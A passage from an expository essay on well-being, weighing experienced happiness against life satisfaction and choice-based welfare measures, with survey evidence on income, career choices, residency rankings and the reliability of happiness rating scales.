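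Velleman makes the same point with an example about marriage. In one life, ten troubled years end in divorce, followed at once by a happy second marriage. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness as the first marriage matures. The bad days are equally bad in both lives. But the person sees them as wasted in the first life and as the foundation of later happiness in the second, and Velleman thinks this can make the second life better.

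On this view, a success is not more valuable just because it comes late. Velleman suspects that a politician who was promised ten successful years, and knew nothing else about his life, wouldn't much mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but would care whether they came at the end of a long rise or just before a fall. Later success changes what the earlier years contribute to the life as a whole, though not how they felt.

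Velleman concludes that people have two separate interests, one in being well off at each moment and the other in having a good life. Changing how much weight strong feelings get would not resolve his disagreement with Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin. If the election and the lottery win produce identical utility profiles, any rule based only on those profiles must rank them equally.

Other philosophers defend the importance of moments. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that narrative factors should count only when they affect our experience. On that view, the election is better for the politician only if he feels better for having earned it. In real life he probably would, which may be part of why the example is persuasive. *A new well-being atomism* holds that the value of a life depends solely on the value of each of its moments, but it offers a broader account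 of what can make a moment good. This doesn't necessarily support using pleasure ratings to value moments, since the +8 Ana enters on her phone for an hour doesn't show whether she had earned that feeling.

Even if Velleman is right, his argument supports a later verdict only when the person knows the relevant facts and is judging how they fit together. A scientist who dies before learning that her work succeeded may have a better life story but never feel satisfied by it. A man who remembers his failures as triumphs is satisfied, though his life story is no better for it. The argument gives little support to the men's choice in the cold-water experiment, because the slightly warmer water was not a reward for the first minute and they learned and achieved nothing by staying in longer.

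### Kahneman's change of view

Kahneman argued against this view for years. When he became interested in well-being, most of the evidence came from versions of the question "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life these days?" According to the LitCharts study guide to his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, this question addresses the remembering self, and Kahneman proposed studying the experiencing self instead. In 2005, Kahneman and Riis described experienced well-being and life satisfaction as distinct but likely to be correlated. They treated experience as primary where the two agreed closely.

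In the book, published in 2011, he admitted that people identify little with the self he had wanted to measure. He wrote "I am my remembering self", and described the experiencing self, which does his living, as "like a stranger to me" (quoted in York University's *The Riddle Of Experience Vs Memory*, 2019).

By 2018 Kahneman had come to doubt that experience could be the only standard. In a Conversations with Tyler interview, Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman answered that people do not seem to want to maximize happiness in that sense. He said they want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and their lives, which leads in "completely different directions". He gave this as one of his reasons for leaving the field. That autumn he told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that satisfaction rests mostly on comparisons, according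 to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*.

At a conference in Oxford in 2022, Kahneman said that he had given up on happiness as the whole solution but had not converted to life satisfaction, as newspaper headlines implied he had. He said his theory of well-being didn't match what people wanted for themselves, he couldn't see how to fix it, and he had moved on to other subjects. Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, replied that people's preferences were less uniform than this suggested. In an informal sample of a few hundred of the school's students, about 60 per cent would choose high life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness, and about 40 per cent the reverse. Dolan added that people often mispredict their feelings, so their goals are not necessarily the best standard. Kahneman answered that he had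 long-term decisions in mind.

Dolan's second point identifies a real weakness in the argument from what people want. Researchers originally measured experience to check people's wants against something else. If wanting an outcome were enough to make it the right standard, the men in the cold-water study would have been right to choose the longer trial, because they wanted it. But hardly anyone prefers the longer trial when the two are described side by side, whereas many people who understand the difference between a pleasant life and one they can look back on with approval still want the second. The argument from what people want is therefore more convincing for careers and marriages than for the cold-water trials.

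### Income and the choice of measure

Research on income shows how much can depend on the standard an analyst uses. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, including whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or sadness.

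Each doubling of income went with a similar rise in ladder ratings. People in households above $120,000 a year rated their lives about 0.23 points higher than people in households between $90,000 and $120,000. But the two groups' reports of positive feelings differed by only about a third of a percentage point, and Kahneman and Deaton found no further improvement in daily emotions above roughly $75,000. On these figures, someone already earning $100,000 who took a better-paid job would expect to rate her life more highly but not to enjoy it more.

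Later research undermined this contrast. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth published an analysis of about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. When prompted on their phones, they rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

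Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found the plateau in Killingsworth's data, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. For the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. They traced the earlier result to the yes-or-no questions. At high incomes, people gave the positive answer to the questions about good feelings 89 per cent of the time, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could barely distinguish the contented from the delighted. They compare this to using a test for dementia to measure intelligence. (Deaton did not take part in the reanalysis.)

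So part of the apparent difference between experience and life evaluation came from a coarse measure of experience. Income and momentary happiness were still only weakly correlated, at 0.09. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Results also vary by survey. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* (2022) describes earlier analyses of American and German data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

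More recent work on national income also finds that the two measures mostly agree. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) used surveys of 177,948 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. It replaced yes-or-no questions with four-point ratings of how often people had felt happy, enjoyed life, or felt sad or depressed in the past week. Across countries, a doubling of GDP per person went with an extra 0.61 points of emotional well-being and 0.93 points of life satisfaction, both on ten-point scales. But people had to recall the past week, which may make their answers more like life-satisfaction ratings than reports from the moment would be.

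The choice of measure still matters when earning more money means giving up something else. Kahneman and Deaton compared several circumstances with having a household income of at least $4,000 a month. In the table below, the association between high income and well-being is set at 1, and a negative number means a circumstance is associated with lower well-being.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Rating of life |
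|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Caring for an elderly or disabled adult | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| No social time yesterday | −7.13 | −0.75 |

Suppose a man takes a job that lifts his household above the $4,000 line but leaves him no time for friends or family. If the associations were causal and could be added, his rating of his life would rise by a quarter of the benefit that high income brings on that measure (1 − 0.75). His positive feelings would fall by about six times the benefit that high income brings to them (1 − 7.13). The job would be a good choice judged by his life rating, but a serious mistake judged by his positive feelings.

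The real gap is probably smaller. A day spent alone affects that day's mood more than a person's view of his whole life, and years of isolation would presumably lower his ladder rating much further. The yes-or-no questions may also understate how much a higher income improves the mood of people who are already happy. But for the job not to reduce positive feelings overall, the true benefit of the income would have to be about seven times as large as Kahneman and Deaton estimated.

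## The case for respecting choices that do not aim at feeling good

The man who gave up his friends for a better-paid job may have needed the money to put his sister through university, and may have been willing to take the job even knowing how lonely it would make him. If so, neither his mood nor his life rating could show that he chose badly, because he wasn't trying to raise either. On this view, a choice is a mistake only if it fails to serve the chooser's own aims, and feeling good is just one of the things people aim at.

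The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended economists' reliance on preferences in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), partly against Kahneman's idea of welfare as a sum of momentary pleasures. Hausman thinks economists shouldn't replace preferences with happiness, because happiness is too ambiguous a notion and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. But he treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, and doesn't think that getting what you prefer is good for you in itself. He thinks this evidence is good only when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit.

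The brother isn't choosing for his own benefit, so his choice is weak evidence about whether the job is good for him. Read similarly doubts whether an episode in which a hero or martyr gives up well-being for others should be judged by that person's total utility. "He made no mistake" and "it was good for him" are therefore separate claims, and much of the case for respecting choices supports only the first.

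Van Gogh's case is harder to dismiss, because he presumably painted at least partly for himself. If he preferred his life of struggle, that doesn't mean he expected to look back on it with satisfaction. He may have just wanted to paint well. Whether he would have been better off with a weaker ambition is a different question from whether he made a mistake in pursuing the one he had.

### The experience machine

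The best-known argument that people want more than good experiences comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know she was in a tank. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we were doing them. He added that everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay out to look after others. Anyone who still refuses apparently wants something besides experience for her own life.

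Later experiments made the refusal look less decisive. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had already been living in such a machine and could either stay or return to their real life. Among those told nothing about that life, roughly half chose to stay. De Brigard suggested that people tend to keep whatever life they are used to, which would lead them to turn down Nozick's offer even if they didn't much care about reality. The philosopher Dan Weijers found that many people refused for reasons Nozick had asked them to ignore, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

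Attachment to the familiar doesn't explain why some students left, though, since they gave up the only life they knew without any promise of a more pleasant one. Some may have been curious, or may have pictured the real world as nicer than the machine. Still, the experiments mostly count against Nozick's assumption that nearly everyone would refuse, and if experience is all that matters, nearly everyone who is reluctant must be confused.

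### Jobs, colleges and sleep

Few people have firm views about thought experiments involving tanks and electrodes. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about more ordinary decisions. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six.

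For each pair of options, most respondents said which one would give them a happier life (some versions asked about life satisfaction or feelings in a typical week) and which one they thought they would choose. Both answers draw on the same beliefs, so a wrong forecast of happiness can't explain why they differ. If a woman says she would be happier with more sleep but would take the higher salary, she is choosing the life she herself expects to be less happy.

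On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table shows five of the scenarios the students faced, leaving out anyone who expected to be equally happy either way. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| First option / second option | Chose the one they expected to be happier with | Chose the first, expected to be happier with the second | Chose the second, expected to be happier with the first |
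|---|---|---|---|
| Apple / orange | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Visiting family / saving the airfare | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| More sleep / more income | 75% | 1% | 23% |
| Selective college / sociable college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion / practical career | 62% | 3% | 35% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit as a check on their method, since people have little reason besides enjoyment to choose an apple over an orange. If the other disagreements between choice and expected happiness were careless mistakes, they should also run about equally in both directions. Instead, 35 per cent of students would take the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion, and only 3 per cent would do the opposite.

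The 83 per cent also doesn't mean that most people care only about happiness, because when everything a person wants favours the same option, we can't tell from her choice which of her aims decided it. Some of the Denver patients chose between a career that would make them famous after death and an easier one, at three different levels of income. At any one level, about 12 per cent chose against their predicted well-being. Among the patients whose answers moved consistently with income, 22 per cent did so at one or more levels.

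The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their own happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. It alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in how strongly they favoured an option, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status added the most. They mattered much more in the choice between a passion and a practical career, where happiness alone explained 24 per cent of the variation and all twelve aspects explained 37 per cent. In that scenario, a one-point advantage in the student's own happiness was associated with a difference of 0.27 points on the six-point choice scale, and a one-point advantage in the family's happiness with a difference of 0.21 points.

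These other aims weren't especially noble. In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being. Only 2 per cent of the Denver patients picked posthumous fame while expecting to be happier with the easier career, and 14 per cent did the reverse.

A sceptic could therefore accept all the figures and still say that people were choosing badly. Benjamin and colleagues describe earlier work in which the psychologist Christopher Hsee and others interpreted similar gaps as mistakes, which people make because they give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any such choices they had made were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them. In their explanations, the students often mentioned the happiness of family and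 friends, or long-term goals such as a career.

People can be wrong about their own mistakes, and the men in the cold-water experiment might have defended their choices too. But those men believed that the long trial had hurt less. The students had just said that they expected to be less happy, so they knew what they were giving up. It is therefore harder to argue that the students were mistaken, at least those who could name something they were getting in return.

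Answers to one of the pilot questions are hard to reconcile with a concern for happiness alone. Students said whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which they thought would have made them happier. Most answered 1990 to both. Among those whose two answers differed, more chose 1990 but expected to have been happier if born in 1950 than the reverse.

### Where to train as a doctor

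All of these choices were hypothetical. The same four economists also studied a real one, how American medical students rank residencies, the hospital programmes where they do three to seven years of specialist training. Students visit programmes, think about them for months and submit a ranking by a fixed deadline. The procedure that matches them with hospitals gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin 2014), the economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools soon after the deadline, before anyone knew the results.

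Each student listed her top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on how happy she would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied she would be with her life, and where it would put her on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. She also rated features such as prestige and location. The economists then estimated how much each feature counted in the students' submitted rankings and in the rankings implied by their predictions of well-being.

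The table shows some of these estimates as probabilities. Each figure is the chance that a student would rank one programme above another that scored 20 points lower on one feature but was otherwise equal. A figure of 50 per cent means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature with a 20-point advantage | Submitted ranking | Happiness during residency | Happiness over the rest of life | Best-possible-life ladder |
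|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| Appeal to spouse or partner | 63% | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 56% | 65% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 71% | 78% | 76% | 78% |

Prestige raised a programme in the students' rankings but not the happiness they expected there. The third column of figures tests an obvious explanation, that residency is an investment and a famous hospital brings happiness later. Students also predicted their happiness for the first ten years of their career, the rest of their career and retirement, and the economists combined these predictions with those for residency, using the weights that best fitted the students' actual choices. Prestige still made almost no difference to the combined happiness. Adding up happiness over these periods is close to the calculation that Kahneman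 and colleagues would want a student to make, but it doesn't reproduce the students' choices even when the weights are fitted to them.

The gap is probably larger than measured, because students reported their rankings first and may have adjusted their predictions to match. However, only about 18 per cent of the students contacted completed the survey. The economists also found that, of two programmes, students often ranked higher the one they predicted would give them greater well-being, despite the different weights. A programme that is ahead on most features can come first under either set of weights.

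Compared with their own predictions of happiness, students' rankings put less weight on whether life would seem worthwhile and more on prestige, so we can't conclude that they gave up happiness for something deeper. Their rankings also put more weight on what suited a partner, which few people would call an error. Benjamin and his coauthors decline to say which set of weights ought to count, and the survey can't settle it. But the students had good information, plenty of time and strong reasons to be careful, so ignorance or carelessness is a less likely explanation for why they departed from what they thought would make them happiest.

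Nobody in either study lived through both options while recording how each moment felt. The results therefore concern predicted utility and don't show whether the choices made people's lives less pleasant. They do show that correcting people's forecasts would not, by itself, lead them to choose what feels best.

### Finding mistakes without measuring pleasure

If people have many aims, an analyst needs a way to recognize mistakes without assuming that they all want to feel good. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose doing this from choices alone wherever possible. In their system, option x is unambiguously better than option y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. They don't look for a true set of preferences behind her behaviour.

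Bernheim and Rangel's rule has to allow for people who choose differently in different circumstances, so they describe each choice by the options and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time, the wording or the default. Suppose Ana adds a film to her options for Sunday, and her plans now depend on when she makes them.

| Options | Choice on Wednesday | Choice on Sunday morning |
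|---|---|---|
| Walk or novel | Walk | Novel |
| Walk or film | Walk | Walk |
| Novel or film | Novel | Novel |
| All three | Walk | Novel |

She never picks the film when she could have the walk or the novel, so both are unambiguously better for her than the film. Her choices between the walk and the novel conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel leave those two unranked. They count this as an advantage over experienced utility, which always produces an answer, even when the evidence from choice is mixed. Bernheim has also argued that attempts to measure well-being directly face "serious conceptual difficulties".

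When a person's choices conflict, an analyst can sometimes resolve the conflict by discarding one of them. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood which options she had because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something relevant or wrongly predicted the consequences. They call such a choice a mistake if it also conflicts with what she chooses when she understands her options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. He knows that traffic comes from the right and doesn't want to be run over, so we can judge his step by what he does when he is paying attention. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from psychology, brain scans or a simple test of what the person knew.

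This method can also reach Kahneman's verdict on the cold-water experiment. An analyst can treat the men's choice as suspect, because their memories misled them, and rely instead on what people choose from side-by-side descriptions of the two trials. Choosing the longer trial then counts as a mistake, without any appeal to total utility. Records of experience are still useful, because the discomfort meter helped to show that the memories were wrong. But they are evidence about what the men knew, and the standard is still what people choose when they know the facts.

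The equivalent for Ana would be to show her the record of her last drizzly climb before she decides. If she understands it and still goes, Bernheim and Rangel would have no reason to reject her choice, even though her total for the day might be 7 points lower.

Deciding which choices to discard is difficult. Some people would trust Ana's Wednesday choice, because she makes it away from the temptation of a warm sofa. Others would trust her Sunday choice, because she doesn't properly appreciate what an afternoon indoors is worth to her until then. Bernheim and Rangel admit that choices can't settle this kind of dispute. Asking Ana which of her two choices she would rather follow only adds a third choice, which she also has to make at a particular time.

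They have a firmer view about addiction. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when the addict meets a cue, such as a place where he used to take the drug. They would therefore disregard what he chooses when a cue is present and go by his other choices. Someone could reply that the cue makes him want the drug more, and that a strong desire isn't a false belief. The case of the medical students raises the same problem in a milder form. A critic might say the students caught an obsession with prestige from their classmates, but they may have no false beliefs about any of the hospitals.

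An analyst who discards very few choices avoids these arguments but may learn little. Bernheim and Rangel concede that people are so inconsistent across all conceivable situations that choice could become "essentially useless as a normative guide". Discarding more choices makes the ranking more complete, but also more dependent on the analyst's reasons for discarding them.

### Valuing the opportunity to choose

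In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden argues that people can value the freedom to choose even if their preferences are incoherent, so he does not try to identify their real preferences. Adding options to a set gives a person more opportunity, whatever she picks. His argument concerns someone who treats all her choices as her own, including those she would now make differently. A diner who wants soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday loses an opportunity if the restaurant drops either dish, and no one has to work out which she truly prefers.

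Sugden is defending consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers, not experts, should decide what they consume. Economists usually defend it by saying that people know what is good for them. Sugden doesn't need that assumption, so evidence that people choose badly weakens his position less. On his view, evidence that people neglect how long an experience lasts, for instance, is no reason to give them fewer options.

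But the amnesic patient is a problem for him, because taking away the left-hand toaster leaves the patient with fewer options, which by this standard can't be an improvement. A defender could say that the patient has no real opportunity to choose a shock he doesn't know about, and that a warning label would give him one. That seems right, but the defender then has to decide how much a person must understand before an option counts as an opportunity. Bernheim and Rangel face much the same question when they decide which choices to discard.

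Sets of options are also hard to compare. A menu of soup and salad offers more than soup alone, but it is not obvious whether it offers more than a menu of pasta and curry. The problem is worse for things that people must share. A government considering a ban on night flights can't let each household near the airport choose its own level of noise. It has to decide for all of them, and it can't work out how much the quiet is worth by counting their options.

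Economists often estimate the value of reducing noise by asking residents what they would pay for it. The answers may be unreliable, because people tend to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about and to underestimate how far they will get used to the noise. A government could instead ask residents to reconstruct the previous day and report how they felt during each part of it, then compare noisy neighbourhoods with quiet ones. This avoids asking anyone to forecast a feeling, but it leaves out anything residents want for reasons other than how they feel. Parents, for example, may care about the effect of noise on their children's schoolwork even if it never spoils their own evenings.

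Evidence about experience is probably most useful in cases like this, where no one can choose individually and stated preferences are unreliable. It is a much less persuasive reason to tell a medical student that she has ranked her hospitals wrongly, because she can give her own predictions of happiness as much weight as she likes.

### Kahneman's replies

Kahneman limited the test to cases where a separate value judgment makes experience the relevant criterion, so it need not apply to a student who cares about her partner's career, or a brother who is paying for a degree. He can therefore answer the charge that he mistakes every sacrifice for an error, but he also concedes a good deal to his critics, because the surveys suggest that other aims matter most in the decisions people consider important. Among the students' scenarios, happiness predicted choice best when the choice was between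 an apple and an orange, and worst when it was between a passion and a practical career.

His other reply is about what should happen once someone has found an error. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether we should respect the amnesic patient's indifference between his toasters, and whether we should respect preferences that ignore the duration of pain. They call this a real dilemma and leave it open. "The point of these observations is not to support paternalism," they write. They dispute one argument against it, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They think there are better arguments, including the value of freedom and the danger that officials will abuse the power to coerce.

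Those arguments hold even when the person is choosing badly, so they are more robust than the usual one. They also allow help that doesn't override anyone's choice. A neighbour could repair the patient's toaster or put a warning on it, and a doctor could show a patient the pain record from an earlier procedure before asking which version she wants next time.

Bernheim and Rangel start from respect for choice, but they give analysts more explicit permission to substitute their own judgment in extreme cases. Nearly all the choices of a young child or someone with severe dementia may be suspect. In such cases, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making works normally, while considering how the person responds emotionally to particular outcomes. The amnesic patient might qualify. Almost anyone who could remember the shock would use the other toaster, and his gasp is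 good evidence that he dislikes the shock as much as they would.

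## Can experience be measured well enough?

We can't tell from the amnesic patient's gasp how much the shock hurts or whether slightly better toast would make up for it, and most feelings don't make people gasp. To judge choices by experience, an analyst needs to know how strong feelings are and how long they last. Kahneman and colleagues consider measuring this "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest".

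### Recording feelings

The most detailed method is continuous rating, in which a person uses a control to report their feelings throughout an episode. The men in the cold-water experiment did this with their discomfort meter. In another 1993 experiment, by Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman, viewers moved a sliding knob while they watched short films, such as one of a coral reef or one of an amputation. The detail is useful because feelings can change quickly. For example, food normally stops being pleasant if someone keeps eating once they are full, so a rating from one moment can't represent the whole meal.

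Having to give ratings might change the experience. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which giving ratings made little or no difference to how people judged the episode afterwards. That is reassuring, but the studies compared later judgments, not the feelings themselves. The bigger limitation is that people can't spend all day adjusting a knob to report how they feel.

Experience sampling prompts people at random moments in ordinary life to report how they feel. It can easily miss short episodes. With six random prompts in a sixteen-hour day, the chance that any of them catches a particular half-hour panic is about 17 per cent. Averaging over many days or many people reduces this error. Averaging doesn't help if people ignore prompts when they are driving, arguing or enjoying themselves too much to answer, because the missing moments then differ from the recorded ones. Someone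 who has answered the same question for months may also stop checking how she feels and enter whatever number she usually gives for that sort of afternoon.

Kahneman and several colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in 2004. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rate how they felt during each one. This covers the whole day and records how long each episode lasted, without interrupting anyone. But the ratings are still day-old memories. A commuter may rate the journey by its worst ten minutes, or by how she thinks commuting generally feels. The method does at least collect durations separately from feelings. Kahneman and colleagues had already recommended asking separately about an episode's length and its average feeling, because people who judge a whole episode at once tend to ignore how long it was.

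Physiological measures, such as recordings of small changes in facial expression, don't depend on how a person uses numbers, and they are especially useful for people who can't describe what they feel. These measures correlate imperfectly with reports and with one another, so Kahneman and colleagues suggest using what the different measures have in common. But a racing heart may mean fear or excitement, and researchers learn what such signs mean largely by comparing them with what people say. Researchers can therefore use physiological measures to catch a careless report, but the measures help little with an error that most people's reports share.

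Some evidence suggests that people's reports of their experience are more than arbitrary numbers. Their ratings of how pleasant a sugar solution tastes, or how much a shock hurts, change in a regular way with the strength of the stimulus, and the pattern is similar from person to person. Observers can also judge discomfort surprisingly well. An observer in the room estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The average of the worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations, compared with 0.67 when patients rated their own discomfort during the procedure.

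### What a scale has to get right

A scale of feelings has its zero at the neutral state, but Kahneman and colleagues describe it as two scales, one for distress and one for pleasure, that meet at zero. A point of pleasure therefore needn't be as large as a point of pain. How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to claim.

| Claim | What the ratings must get right |
|---|---|
| Adding a painful minute did not improve the episode | Which feelings are worse than neutral |
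| One episode felt worse than another at every moment | The order of feelings, with the numbers meaning the same both times |
| Three minutes of strong pain are better than ten minutes of mild pain | How much worse one level is than another |

Suppose a dentist can treat a tooth quickly or slowly, and a patient who has had both treatments rates her pain from 0 (none) to 10. She rates the fast treatment 8 for three minutes and the slow one 3 for ten minutes. The dentist can also follow the slow treatment with a rinse that has no benefit, which she rates 1 for five minutes. In the last column below, each point above 5 counts as three, which stretches the upper half of the scale.

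| Treatment | Total pain as reported | Total pain with the top stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 24 | 42 |
| Slow | 30 | 30 |
| Slow with rinse | 35 | 35 |

A patient who asks for the slow treatment is choosing more pain according to the reported numbers, but less pain on the stretched scale. The ranking of the treatments reverses if a point in the upper half of the scale represents more than about 1.7 times as much pain as a point in the lower half, and we can't determine from the ratings alone whether it does.

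Stretching the pain scale can't justify the rinse. However much pain a 1 stands for, five more minutes of it add to the total, unless a 1 isn't painful at all. So even this simple judgment depends on where the zero point is. Someone who has had a dull ache for years may call it a zero, and his record would then show hours of mild pain as neutral.

The analyst also has to assume that a rating of 4 means the same thing on both occasions. Kahneman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and admit that it is likely to fail when the situations are very different, as when comparing a baby's experiences with an adult's. It was fairly safe in the cold-water experiment, where each man did nearly the same thing twice, seven minutes apart. Even if comparison with the worse pain just before led the men to exaggerate how much the last half-minute had improved, the extra time still hurt. The assumption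 is harder to defend when someone compares a job she had at 25 with one she has at 50.

### Bond and Lang's objection

Most research on happiness compares groups of people, often with a coarse scale. The General Social Survey, for instance, asks Americans whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that answers like these can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

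To illustrate their argument, suppose happiness on some scale is normally distributed (bell-shaped) in two groups. Group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2, so group A seems happier on average and group B is more spread out. Now replace each person's happiness h with exp(h), which keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the new mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), or about 4.5 for group A and 6.0 for group B, so group B now has the higher average. We can't tell from the survey which scale is right, because each person would tick the same box on either.

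Such a reversal is always possible if the variances differ at all. When the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, the transformation has to stretch the bottom of the scale instead. An analyst could rule out these reversals by showing that the variances are exactly equal, but a statistical test that finds no difference doesn't prove this. Without assuming a particular distribution, the conditions for ranking two groups are even stricter. On a three-point scale, for example, nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group can choose the highest.

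In an empirical companion to the paper, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average happiness often fails to rise as a country gets richer. In the American data, stretching the bottom of the scale turned the slightly negative relation between national income and happiness into a positive one.

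Where there were enough answer categories, Bond and Lang also tested the assumption that different groups report happiness in the same way, and rejected it every time. They point out that with only three categories, nobody can tell whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

One reply is to compare medians. Stretching the scale can't change which group's middle person is happier, so group A stays ahead in the example, by about 2.7 to 2.2. Medians may be good enough for some comparisons between groups, but they are a poor substitute for total utility because they can leave out brief pain. For example, in a ten-minute period that includes the fast dental treatment, the median moment is painless.

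Another reply uses the time people take to answer. They tend to answer faster when their feeling is well inside a category than when it is near the boundary, so response times give some information about how feelings are distributed within each category.

### How people use the numbers

Bond and Lang show that some rescaling can reverse a result, but not that people use scales in the way the reversal requires. To investigate this, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then arranged the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The numbers started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer.

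Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven the spacing is with

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest possible standard deviation of the gaps).

C is 0 if all the gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. The average C was about 0.17 after corrections for careless answers and incomplete adjustment of the sliders. Very few people had a C above 0.5, and about 36 per cent said they had meant to make the gaps equal. Other methods mostly gave similar or smaller averages. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which showed how many centimetres each step on the scale represented.

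Mild unevenness can still be enough to reverse a trade-off. On an 11-point scale, counting each point above 5 as three gives a C of 0.17, which is what Kaiser and Lepinteur found on average. The dental treatments change places at a C of only 0.08. (An average respondent needn't stretch the top of the scale in particular, and someone who stretched the bottom would make the slow treatment look even worse.)

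Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same contrast when they reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some order-preserving change of scale could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of the estimates, but only about 25 per cent if C was capped at 0.20. Changes that mild could reverse almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. So research on whether something goes with higher or lower well-being is mostly safe from this problem.

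Estimates of how much something matters depend on how far apart the points on a well-being scale are assumed to be. Using a survey of 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated the extra income that would offset the loss of well-being associated with unemployment. For someone with an income of $54,000, it was about $226,000 a year if the points were evenly spaced. When they allowed uneven spacing, with a C of up to 0.20, the estimate ranged from about $186,000 to $312,000.

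The slider task shows how people space the numbers when asked to, which may not match how far apart the feelings are. An earlier argument for even spacing was that two common statistical methods usually give similar results, though one treats the ratings as evenly spaced and the other treats them only as ordered. But Fabian and colleagues (2024) point out that the two methods usually rely on closely related assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Each one-point drop in people's ratings of their jobs or homes also predicts a roughly similar rise in the chance that they will later leave. This supports even spacing, but it uses people's choices to check the ratings, which is awkward if the ratings are meant to check people's choices.

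Some people round their answers to a few favourite numbers instead of using the whole scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts who does this. As a result, standard estimates have understated how much life satisfaction rises with income and made education look less beneficial than it is.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for differences in how people use rating scales by asking questions that have the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Their main sample was 3,358 workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some gave higher numbers in general and some used more of the scale, and they carried these habits into ratings of their own well-being. Correcting for the habits and for random answering errors reduced the apparent inequality in well-being by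 more than half. It hardly changed which personal characteristics went with life satisfaction, but it changed several results for anxiety. In The Unjournal's evaluation of the paper, Caspar Kaiser (of Kaiser and Lepinteur) praised the method and asked for more diverse and reliable samples.

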